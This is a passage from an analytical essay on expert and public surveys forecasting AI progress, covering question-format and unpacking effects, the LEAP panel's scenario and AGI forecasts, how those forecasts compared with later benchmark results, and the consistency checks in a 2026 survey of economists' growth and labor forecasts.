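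Neither answer should count as what the public really believes. Superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260. That is more than 100,000 times the public's "1 in X" answer about AI.

Effects of this size can't occur for events that people consider about as likely as not. A probability of 50% can at most double, and although it could fall a long way, people asked about HLMI are not deciding whether it is probable or almost impossible. The extinction forecast fell from 5% to almost zero, a change of about five percentage points, while the two question formats in 2016 differed by 20 points on the chance of HLMI within 40 years. The ratio does matter for other purposes, such as deciding whether a government should spend heavily to prevent extinction, which may depend on whether the risk is 1 in 20 or 1 in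 15 million.

AI Impacts pointed out that in 2016 the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and 0.01% for the automation of all occupations, "a factor of a thousand". But respondents who think full automation that soon is almost impossible could write 0%, 0.01% or 1% and mean much the same thing. The median times to a 50% chance, 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for all occupations, are a better measure of the disagreement.

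### Naming the hard occupations

The format effect concerns how people express an answer. Another well-known effect concerns what comes to mind before they answer. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described it in *Support Theory* (1994), which proposes that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description, or hypothesis, has some amount of support, s, which reflects how much evidence for it comes to mind. The judged probability of hypothesis A, as opposed to its alternative B, is

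P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

The important assumption is that a general description has no more support than its parts combined, and usually has less. Naming the parts, called unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the ones they had considered more vivid.

In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to various causes. On average they gave "natural causes" 58%, but they gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and "other natural causes" 33%, which adds up to 73%. Similarly, they gave unnatural causes 32% as a single category and 53% when it was divided into accidents, homicides and others. The narrower categories therefore add up to 126%, even though every death belongs to exactly one of them.

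Unpacking a hypothesis into specific cases makes it seem more likely. Full automation by 2050 requires every occupation to be automatable by then, so thinking of hard occupations, such as surgeon or AI researcher, unpacks the hypothesis that some occupation will be left. This should make full automation seem less likely by any given year and move its forecast date later.

Right before respondents estimated a date for full automation, they estimated dates for automating four named jobs and a very hard one they chose themselves. AI Impacts (2022) labeled this block of questions "HLMI via jobs" in its questionnaire, evidently because the designers saw it as another way to ask about the same milestone.

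Support theory also gives a rough estimate of how strong the effect would have to be. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 curves, the chance of automating all occupations reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. A probability of 50% means equal support for "every" and "some are left", while 20% means four times as much support for "some are left". If the two milestones are the same event, unpacking would have to multiply the support for "some are left" by at least four.

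In the experiment on deaths, the increase from 58% to 73% roughly doubled the odds, from about 1.4 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1. An effect of that size would reduce an even chance to one in three. So unpacking could plausibly account for a good part of the gap, but it would have to be stronger than in this experiment to account for the full drop to one in five. This is only a rough guide, since estimating causes of death is very different from imagining the end of human labor.

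The 2016 answers fit the idea that respondents had their hardest case in mind. For the occupation they expected to be among the last, the median answers for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years. For all occupations they were 50, 90 and 200 years. But this pattern is also what good reasoning would produce, because all occupations are automatable exactly when the last one is. (Strictly, the 90 should not be lower than the 100.)

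Unpacking a question can make the answer more or less accurate. Natural causes account for roughly nine in ten American deaths, so the students' unpacked estimate of 73% was closer to the truth than their packed estimate of 58%. For unnatural causes, their packed estimate was closer. Researchers who forecast when AI will do "every task" without thinking of any hard tasks may well be too early, while those who have just thought of the hardest job they can may be too late.

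### Surveys on a graded scale

Three other surveys from the same period either did not use the word "every" or allowed something short of it. They are too old to show what researchers think now, but they help show how the word affects forecasts.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked the same people about jobs and machine intelligence. Early in 2017 he surveyed 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. They judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades, then estimated when HLMI would arrive. Walsh defined HLMI less strictly than Grace did, as a computer that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

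| Group | Occupations at risk within two decades (mean, out of 70) | Median date for an even chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2065 |
| AI experts | 31.1 | 2061 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 | 2039 |

These answers fit together well. The non-experts expected 52% of the occupations to be at risk by about 2037, and they put an even chance of machines doing "most" professions at 2039. The experts expected 41% to 44% to be at risk by 2037, which is less than half, and their dates for machines doing most professions were more than two decades later. Individuals who expected HLMI later also tended to think fewer occupations were at risk. The match is partly luck, because the 70 occupations were not a representative sample. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had chosen them for a 2013 study because they could be classified with confidence. "At risk" is also vaguer than "automatable".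 Still, people can evidently give compatible answers to both kinds of question.

Walsh's respondents also went through far more occupations than Grace's before they dated HLMI, yet the experts' dates of 2061 and 2065 were close to the 2016 survey's HLMI date of 2061. This does not refute the unpacking explanation. If the milestone is "most professions", a few hard-to-automate occupations cannot prevent it, and a list that includes easier ones may even make it seem closer.

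*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and got 164 complete responses. It asked about AI's ability to do different shares of "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of them already, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents also estimated when there would be an even chance that AI systems could collectively do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical human. The median estimates were 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% and 50 years for 99%.

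The two sets of answers roughly agree. If the share of tasks rises steadily from 40% in five years to 60% in ten, it passes half after about seven and a half years, compared with ten years when people gave the date directly. But the forecast wait for 99% of tasks is twice as long as for 90%, so the date for "every task" must depend heavily on how literally people take "every". Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave answers that amounted to "never" for 99% of tasks, but only five did so for half of them.

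In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about a single threshold: when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their main sample was researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and the pooled forecast of the 289 who answered this question reached a 50% chance in 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people from Grace's 2016 survey, using its original "every task" definition. Among the 49 whose answers could be matched, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change.

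Here are the even-chance dates side by side, with the 2016 survey for comparison:

| Survey | Milestone | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation | 2138 |
| Walsh, 2017 (experts) | Most professions | 2061–2065 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 50% of paid tasks | 2028 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks | 2043 |
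| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |

Experts asked to date a single general milestone said about 2060, whether it was "most professions", "over 90% of tasks" or "every task". These are very different achievements, as Gruetzemacher's respondents recognized when they saw several shares in a row. People who get only one such question seem to date a general idea of human-level AI and pay little attention to the exact threshold. If so, the HLMI date is not really a forecast about every task. The occupation questions made the last few cases much harder to overlook, and they produced the only date in the table in the next century.

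Respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey expected AI to do 90% of tasks 17 years earlier than Zhang and colleagues' respondents did, but the surveys reached different people and used different formats. Gruetzemacher's survey included attendees of a conference on human-level AI, who gave earlier dates, and used only the fixed-probabilities format for these forecasts. The format alone might explain most of the difference. Zhang's date, which pooled two formats, was 41 years away. If the fixed-probabilities format gave a time 57% shorter than the other format, and both differed from 41 years by the same ratio, the two times would be about 27 and 63 years, the shorter of which is close to the 25 years that Gruetzemacher's respondents gave.

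A graded scale does seem to shrink the gap. Researchers surveyed in 2018 put the automation of 99% of tasks only 50 years away, while those surveyed in 2016 put full automation of labor 122 years away. But some of that reduction comes from leaving out the last 1%, which may be where people expect the delay. None of these surveys asked when half, 90%, 99% and all of *occupations* would be automatable. If researchers gave similar dates for tasks and occupations up to 99% and different dates for 100%, the word "every" would explain the gap. If the dates were already decades apart at 50%, researchers would have to think that jobs are much harder to automate than the tasks that make them up.

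## One expert panel on AI scenarios, AGI dates and the economy

Most of the surveys so far put each question to a different group of people, so nobody can tell whether any one researcher held inconsistent views. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, makes this easier to check because it questions the same people every month about what AI will be able to do and how it will affect work, investment and society.

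### Who answers, and how questions resolve

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Of the experts, 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in industry and 68 are economists. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

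Panelists who forecast a quantity usually give a 25th percentile, a 75th percentile, and a middle estimate that they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. For example, the median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, and the median 25th percentile was 9%. Murphy and colleagues used such answers to attribute 49% of the overall spread of forecasts to experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% to disagreement between experts.

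The institute will settle many questions with a published number, such as a test score or an investment total. No statistic shows whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, so it will settle that question and a few others by what panelists say later. This lets it score forecasts on important but vague matters, but panelists have to predict other panelists' opinions as well as how AI will develop.

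### A share of votes reported as a probability

The panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, but nearly all scientific breakthroughs still come from people. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels, develops cancer cures by itself and does years of research in days or weeks.

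The survey then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. (Murphy and colleagues reported averages here, and not their usual medians, so that the three figures would add up to 100%.)

When the results came out in November 2025, the institute described the 23% as the probability that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Critics objected that forecasters had not been asked for a probability. One forecaster might be 99% sure that 30% of panelists will choose the slow scenario, and another only 51% sure, but both would answer 30%.

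The question is confusing even for a careful respondent, as another of the critics' examples shows. Someone might see a 51% chance of AI progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and a 49% chance of almost no progress. Their median forecast for the share choosing "rapid" is 100%, because that outcome is more likely than not, but their average forecast is 51%. The institute scores answers by squared error, which rewards giving the average, but few people would work that out in the middle of a long survey.

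If a panelist reports the average, their answer S depends on three beliefs: the probability p of rapid progress, the share a of panelists who will recognize it if it happens, and the share b who will choose "rapid" even if it does not happen.

S = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 15% if it does not, should answer 22%. So a person who thinks rapid progress is quite unlikely can still give an answer close to the published figure. The answer always equals the person's probability of rapid progress only if panelists never choose wrongly.

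The institute's researchers asked panelists to predict their peers' verdict because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the forecasts can't be scored without an agreed way to settle that. The question also works for a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens, since that person can still predict the others' verdict accurately. These are good reasons to include the question, but its answers still aren't probabilities of the scenarios. The critics suggested asking for both the predicted verdict and the probabilities, which would take panelists a few more minutes.

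By early December 2025 the institute had changed its text to say that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question correctly, but some panelists may have answered a different one. At least one superforecaster admitted to answering as if the question asked for a plain probability, and others probably did the same, since the scenarios and instructions ran to more than three pages. The 23% is therefore likely a mix of probabilities and predicted vote shares, in unknown proportions.

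Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post about the panel's fifth survey left out important nuance from the full report.

### A 20% chance of AGI by 2039

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in its eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Under this definition, running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labor.

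Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then assumed that this will happen and estimated when. To get an overall chance for each year, one multiplies the two answers:

| Year | Chance by then if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
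| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The multiplication is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the experts' individual products. It is still needed, because the median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panel gives AGI by 2039 a lower chance than the 23% it gives the rapid scenario by 2030. This looks odd, because an AI that beats every software engineer and does years of research in days sounds at least close to AGI. The mismatch is larger if both deadlines are 2030, since smooth curves that roughly fit the three dates in the table put the overall chance of AGI by the end of that year at only about 2% to 5%.

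The difference in survey dates does not help reconcile the two answers. Panelists answered the scenario question in mid-2025 and the AGI question in spring 2026, and they came to expect more from AI in between. If their AGI forecasts shifted in the same way, they would have given AGI by 2039 an even lower chance in 2025.

The definitions partly explain the gap between the panel's AGI dates and its scenario forecasts. AGI has to cover every non-physical occupation and be for sale, whereas the rapid scenario only has to be the closest of three descriptions, and its systems need only exist. A world with superb AI programmers and scientists but mediocre AI therapists might therefore count as rapid without counting as AGI. The scenario's cost limit is stricter, however, because its AI can cost no more than the human. A footnote in the institute's summary sets a higher bar for AGI, describing it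 as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who had that description in mind would have given later dates.

But the definitions seem unlikely to account for nine years. AI that compresses years of research into days would presumably also speed up work on its own remaining weaknesses. Suppose a panelist gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030, and gives AGI by 2039 a 90% chance if that scenario happens and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.15, or about 32%. To get down to 20%, the panelist would have to think AGI very unlikely in the 2030s unless AI progress is already rapid by 2030.

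Comparing an average with a median exaggerates the tension. If four-fifths of experts answered 10% for the rapid scenario and the rest answered 75%, the average would be 23% but the median only 10%. In a separate survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, the average for the rapid scenario was 14% and the median 10%. Applying the same ratio to LEAP's 23% average would give a median of about 16%, still several times the chance of AGI by 2030 implied by the curves.

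The resolution rules could explain most of the rest. Panelists forecast a share of votes in the scenario question and the chance of a majority in the AGI question. A panelist who is sure that 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid" should put the share at 23% but the chance of a majority at zero. Suppose the typical answer for the rapid scenario was 16%, and came from a panelist who expected 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if that scenario happened and 12% if it did not. Solving the equation above for p gives (16 − 12) / (85 − 12), or about 5%, which is within the range for AGI by 2030.

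The panel's figures do not prove that its members contradict themselves, because there may be no conflict if most of them predicted vote shares as instructed. If most gave plain probabilities instead, their two forecasts are hard to reconcile, and the definitions and the use of averages explain only part of the difference.

The institute could compare each person's answer about scenarios with the same person's chance of AGI, because 264 experts and superforecasters completed both surveys. In the eighth survey, it also asked when the rapid scenario will arrive, although its summary gives only the AGI dates. Comparing those two sets of dates would be better, because the same people gave both in the same month. If panelists expect the rapid scenario well before AGI, they must see the two as quite different achievements. If they put the dates close together, the 23% from 2025 was probably not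 a probability.

### Economic forecasts from the same panel

The panel rates AI's importance higher than one would expect from its AGI dates. Panelists rated AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). In spring 2026 experts on average gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. These add up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity, up from 63% in 2025.

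The chance of level 9 or above was 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Taken at face value, these figures imply at least a 15% chance that AI will rival agriculture in its effect on society before the panel agrees that AGI exists. The two forecasts are consistent, because a technology can transform society without outperforming the best professionals in every field. But people usually expect the reverse, that AI will be highly capable and have only modest effects.

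The panel's forecasts for particular parts of the economy are much more moderate. In 2025 the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. That would leave about 4.5% fewer white-collar jobs than on trend. The panel also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%.

The forecast that AI will assist with 18% of work hours in 2030 also implies only a moderate gain. Murphy and colleagues put the share at about 4% in late 2024. If assistance makes an hour of work 25% more productive (an invented figure), raising the share by 14 percentage points adds 3.5% to output per hour, or about 0.6% a year over six years. That would be welcome in any rich country, but it is far less than the growth that some heads of AI companies predict.

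These forecasts fit the AGI dates well. With an 80% chance of no AGI by 2039, a median forecast for 2030 or 2040 describes a world without it. Even a 75th-percentile forecast may not reflect AGI, because the 20% of outcomes with AGI could all lie above it. Testing whether panelists expect AGI to change the economy would require forecasts for after 2050 or for the top 10% of outcomes.

The ratings on Silver's scale are harder to reconcile with the economic forecasts, because these experts consider it likely that AI will be as important as electricity by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports forecasts made in late 2025 for top AI companies. The median expert expected them to be worth $32 million per employee at the end of 2040, up from $14.2 million. That is growth of about 5.5% a year, which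 seems low for firms supplying a technology as important as electricity. The forecast could still be right if competition passes most of the gains to customers, or if the companies hire many more people as they grow.

One forecast in the same survey was far more dramatic. The median expert saw an even chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each have reported a valuation of $10 billion or more. Three such companies could exist without much effect on national employment, so this forecast is compatible with the others. But it suggests that the panelists' modest forecasts for the whole economy don't come from a belief that AI will be weak.

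In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported another finding from the institute, that about 80% of each group surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. The article does not name the groups or give the wording of the question, but the figure appears to be a share of people rather than a probability. If everyone surveyed gave rapid progress a 23% chance, 100% of them could still say that they expected little change. The finding is therefore compatible with a substantial minority chance of rapid progress. It also fits the forecast that AI will equal electricity by 2040, provided that most of the change comes after 2030.

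### How the early forecasts have fared

AI has already exceeded some of the panel's forecasts of its abilities. Benjamin Todd, one of the panelists, compared several of them with later results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) consists of difficult programming problems. The time horizon, from the research organization METR, is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

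| Measure | Panel's forecast | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize problem | 60% chance by 2040 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
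| Share of work assisted by AI | About 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The forecasts are the median expert's, except for the last row, where Todd gives the figure that most forecasters expected.

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Only 23% of experts had a middle estimate of 90% or more on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level four years early. AI researchers outside the panel did no better. Todd cites AI Impacts' fourth survey, from December 2024, in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing open problem. The previous year's median was slightly earlier, at 2050.

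The programming result is less solid than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points. When panelists made their forecasts, the best models had each solved one problem. The median forecast amounted to two solved problems for 2026 and five for 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five soon after the survey closed. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute accepted that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and noted that experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake on three older benchmarks.

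The experts' forecast for METR's time horizon is probably years too late. The median expert expected the longest time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, before the survey ended, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of 2026, which he considered on track in October, and eight hours is less than half a doubling beyond that.

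Todd gives two reasons for his own underestimates, and these may also apply to other panelists. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps. But scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be much closer to a high one than it looks.

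If panelists made similar mistakes about AGI, their AGI dates are too late as well. They gave those dates in the spring of 2026, before AI had scored 94% on FrontierMath and before the September announcement about a Millennium Prize problem. But large errors about benchmarks need not mean equally large errors about AGI, because many professional tasks lack the clear answers that benchmarks have.

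The forecasts about use and revenue were also too low, though by less. AI assisted with 5.7% of work at the end of 2025, about 1.4 times what most forecasters expected. The share has to grow by about 26% a year to reach the 18% forecast for 2030. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

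Forecasts for the whole economy have held up better. Todd notes that most forecasters did not expect AI to have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it has not. A panelist who had known in 2025 how good AI would become, and raised their economic forecasts to match, would so far have been less accurate. This supports the view that there is a long delay between capability and economic effect, but a year or so is too short to distinguish a lag of five years from one of thirty.

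## The 2026 economists' survey and its consistency checks

A survey that tests whether people expect better AI to mean a bigger economy has to ask for economic forecasts under several AI futures and for the probability of each future. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked respondents for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then for forecasts of growth, employment and other outcomes under each scenario and overall. Because each respondent answered all of these questions, the researchers could check whether that person's answers were consistent.

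The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from think tanks and similar organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 invited experts completed it. The economists who did were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to the underrepresented groups. Without the weights, for example, the median economist's forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress would be 58% instead of the published 55%, and the matching growth forecast would be 4.0% a year instead of 3.5%.

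### Three scenarios for the end of 2030

The scenarios are much like the ones LEAP's panelists had seen, and they cover physical work, science and software. In the slow scenario, robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though more slowly than most people. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take a person up to five days and could replace nearly all of a company's customer service staff. Robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, robots can wash the dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and AI agents can manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive could.

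This survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice among a panel of experts at the end of 2030, so its answers are probabilities, unlike those in LEAP's first survey. Economists on average gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The average probability of rapid progress was 16.1% among AI experts, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public.

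The economists saw LEAP's average predicted vote shares (29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%) before they answered. This may have anchored their answers for moderate progress, where their average is within a percentage point of LEAP's, but they were clearly willing to depart from the panel on the other two scenarios.

### Growth and participation

These are the median economist's forecasts:

| Outcome | Overall | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
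|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Participation rate, start of 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Participation rate, start of 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

In their online summary, Karger and colleagues give 59.1% for participation in 2030 under rapid progress. The difference seems to come from leaving out people without usable answers for both years.

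The other groups expected growth similar to the economists' forecasts overall, but higher growth under rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the median AI expert forecast 5.3% a year in that scenario, the median member of the public 4.5% and the median superforecaster 4.0%. No group's median forecast was near the 30% a year that some writers on AI have discussed. Respondents were also very uncertain. The median economist's 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress were 1.0% and 7.0%.

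The overall forecast of 2.5% growth is close to the 2.4% average of the latest five-year period, but it is optimistic compared with professional forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and others, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s were 1.3% and 1.6%. Small differences in growth add up over time. If growth rose to 3.5%, the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than if growth stayed at 2.5%.

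The economists' participation forecasts are further from official ones. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for Congress, expects it to average 62.1% in 2046–2050. The economists' overall forecast for 2050 is almost four points below CBO's. Karger and colleagues describe the expected declines in their abstract as small and consistent with demographic shifts, but CBO, which also has to account for an aging population, expects hardly any decline. The median economist expects 59.2% even if AI progress is slow, so most of the disagreement with CBO does not depend on fast AI progress.

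The survey's estimate of 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050 comes from these participation forecasts. The participation rate, 62% in early 2026, is forecast to fall by 7 points under rapid progress and by 2.8 points under slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which they round down to 10 million. The estimate includes only people who have left the labor force, not everyone who has lost a job.

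### The tension and the economists' reasons

Karger and colleagues describe "an apparent tension" in these results. Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61.4% chance, yet their overall forecasts for growth and total factor productivity (TFP) differ little from recent experience. The median economist expected TFP growth to rise from just under 1% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. The information technology boom of the late 1990s arguably added 0.65 points.

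Part of the tension comes from the timing of the questions. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. The growth forecasts cover the five years up to the beginning of 2030, and the participation forecasts are for that same moment, almost a year before the date of the scenarios. Someone who expects AI to reach the rapid scenario only in late 2030 could reasonably expect little effect on growth before then. The forecasts for the late 2040s are therefore a much better test.

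In written explanations of their growth forecasts, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electrification, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others pointed to trade wars, climate change, an aging population and falling immigration, or to the time it takes to build power plants, chip factories and data centers. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce output, through social unrest, war or large numbers of people leaving work.

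An aging population or a trade war would lower growth in every scenario, so these reasons can explain why the overall forecast is modest, but not why the forecasts for slow and rapid progress are so close. Adoption lags and shortages of power or chips can explain the small gap, because they limit how much an economy gains from better AI. Lags are a good explanation for 2030 but a less convincing one for the late 2040s, when firms will have had 15 years or more to adopt the machines of the rapid scenario and forecast growth is still only 1.5 percentage points higher than under slow progress. Whether or not growth theory allows such a small effect, the economists gave reasons for expecting one.

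Many respondents had a more technical reason for their TFP forecasts. AI requires heavy investment in computers and energy, so much of the gain in output per hour would come from extra capital and not count toward TFP. The forecasts reflect this, with the median economist expecting labor productivity to grow by 3.2% a year to 2030 under rapid progress, but TFP by only 2.0%.

Because the scenario forecasts are so close together, the overall forecast hardly depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose an economist raises the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% and lowers the chance of slow progress by the same amount. Using the median forecasts, forecast growth to 2030 rises by 0.14 × (3.3 − 2.0), or about 0.2 percentage points. Even certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 3.3%.

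LEAP ran a shortened version of the survey with a second group of economists in February 2026. The median economist in that group gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, yet both groups forecast overall growth of 2.5% to 2030. So if economists come to think rapid progress is more likely, their growth forecasts probably won't move much unless they also change their minds about what such AI would do.

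### Seven flags

The researchers ran seven checks, which they call flags, on each person's middle estimates. Let q be the overall forecast, let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of those scenarios. An answer raised a flag in these cases:

1. The overall forecast is very far from the one the scenarios imply: |q − q\*| > 5 × |q|, where q\* = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃.
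2. The overall forecast is outside the range of the scenario forecasts: q < min(q₁, q₂, q₃) or q > max(q₁, q₂, q₃).
3. The scenario forecasts are out of order: neither q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃ nor q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ q₃.
4. Faster AI progress moves the outcome in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expect.
5. Faster AI progress moves the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050.
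6. A forecast is outside preset limits, L ≤ q ≤ U. For growth these are −2% and 30% a year, and for participation 25% and 85%.
7. The forecast shares of the labor force that are unemployed (u) or in white-collar (w), blue-collar (b) and service (s) jobs add up to too much: u + w + b + s > 100%.

Many of these flags can catch sensible answers. For example, someone who says that moderately good AI would create jobs while extremely good AI would destroy them would raise Flag 3. The researchers mainly wanted to find typing errors and misunderstandings. Only Flag 2, the range rule for medians, catches answers that must be wrong however the person's uncertainty is distributed.

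Flag 1 is extremely lenient, although it looks like the most demanding check because it uses the probabilities. For a growth forecast of 2.5%, the permitted difference is 5 × 2.5, or 12.5 points, so the answer raises the flag only if the scenarios imply growth above 15% or below −10%. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance, expects 30% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise, and still forecasts 2.5% overall. The scenarios imply 13.2%, so the answer passes. The flag is useless for participation, because a forecast of 61% would raise it only if the scenarios implied an impossible rate, above 366% or below −244%.

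Unless the factor of 5 is a misprint, Flag 1 could catch little more than misplaced decimal points. A tolerance of 20% would have been much more informative, although it would also have flagged some respondents whose forecasts were consistent but had different means and medians.

After collecting the answers, the researchers emailed every economist, AI expert and superforecaster whose answers were flagged, explained the check and listed the flagged answers. They said nobody had to change a forecast that reflected their real beliefs, and offered $50 to people who spent substantial time on the review. They did not contact members of the public.

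Flag 2 was the only ground for exclusion. If someone raised it for an outcome and did not revise the answer, the researchers removed all of that person's forecasts of the outcome for that year. The main charts also leave out anyone who lacks a forecast for one of the two years. The samples in those charts are therefore smaller:

| Group | Completed the survey | In the growth chart | In the participation chart |
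|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| General public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

The consistency check excluded 35% of public respondents for growth and 44% for participation, which is a lot for such a weak test. This does not show that economists reason more consistently, because only the economists had a chance to correct their mistakes.

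The revisions and exclusions barely changed the results. The economists' overall growth forecasts stayed at 2.5%, and their forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. Across all four groups, the overall and rapid-scenario medians moved by at most half a percentage point for growth and 1.1 points for participation. The published medians therefore do not depend on a few confused respondents. Their stability does not show that the remaining answers are consistent, however, because anyone whose overall forecast fell within the range stayed in the sample.

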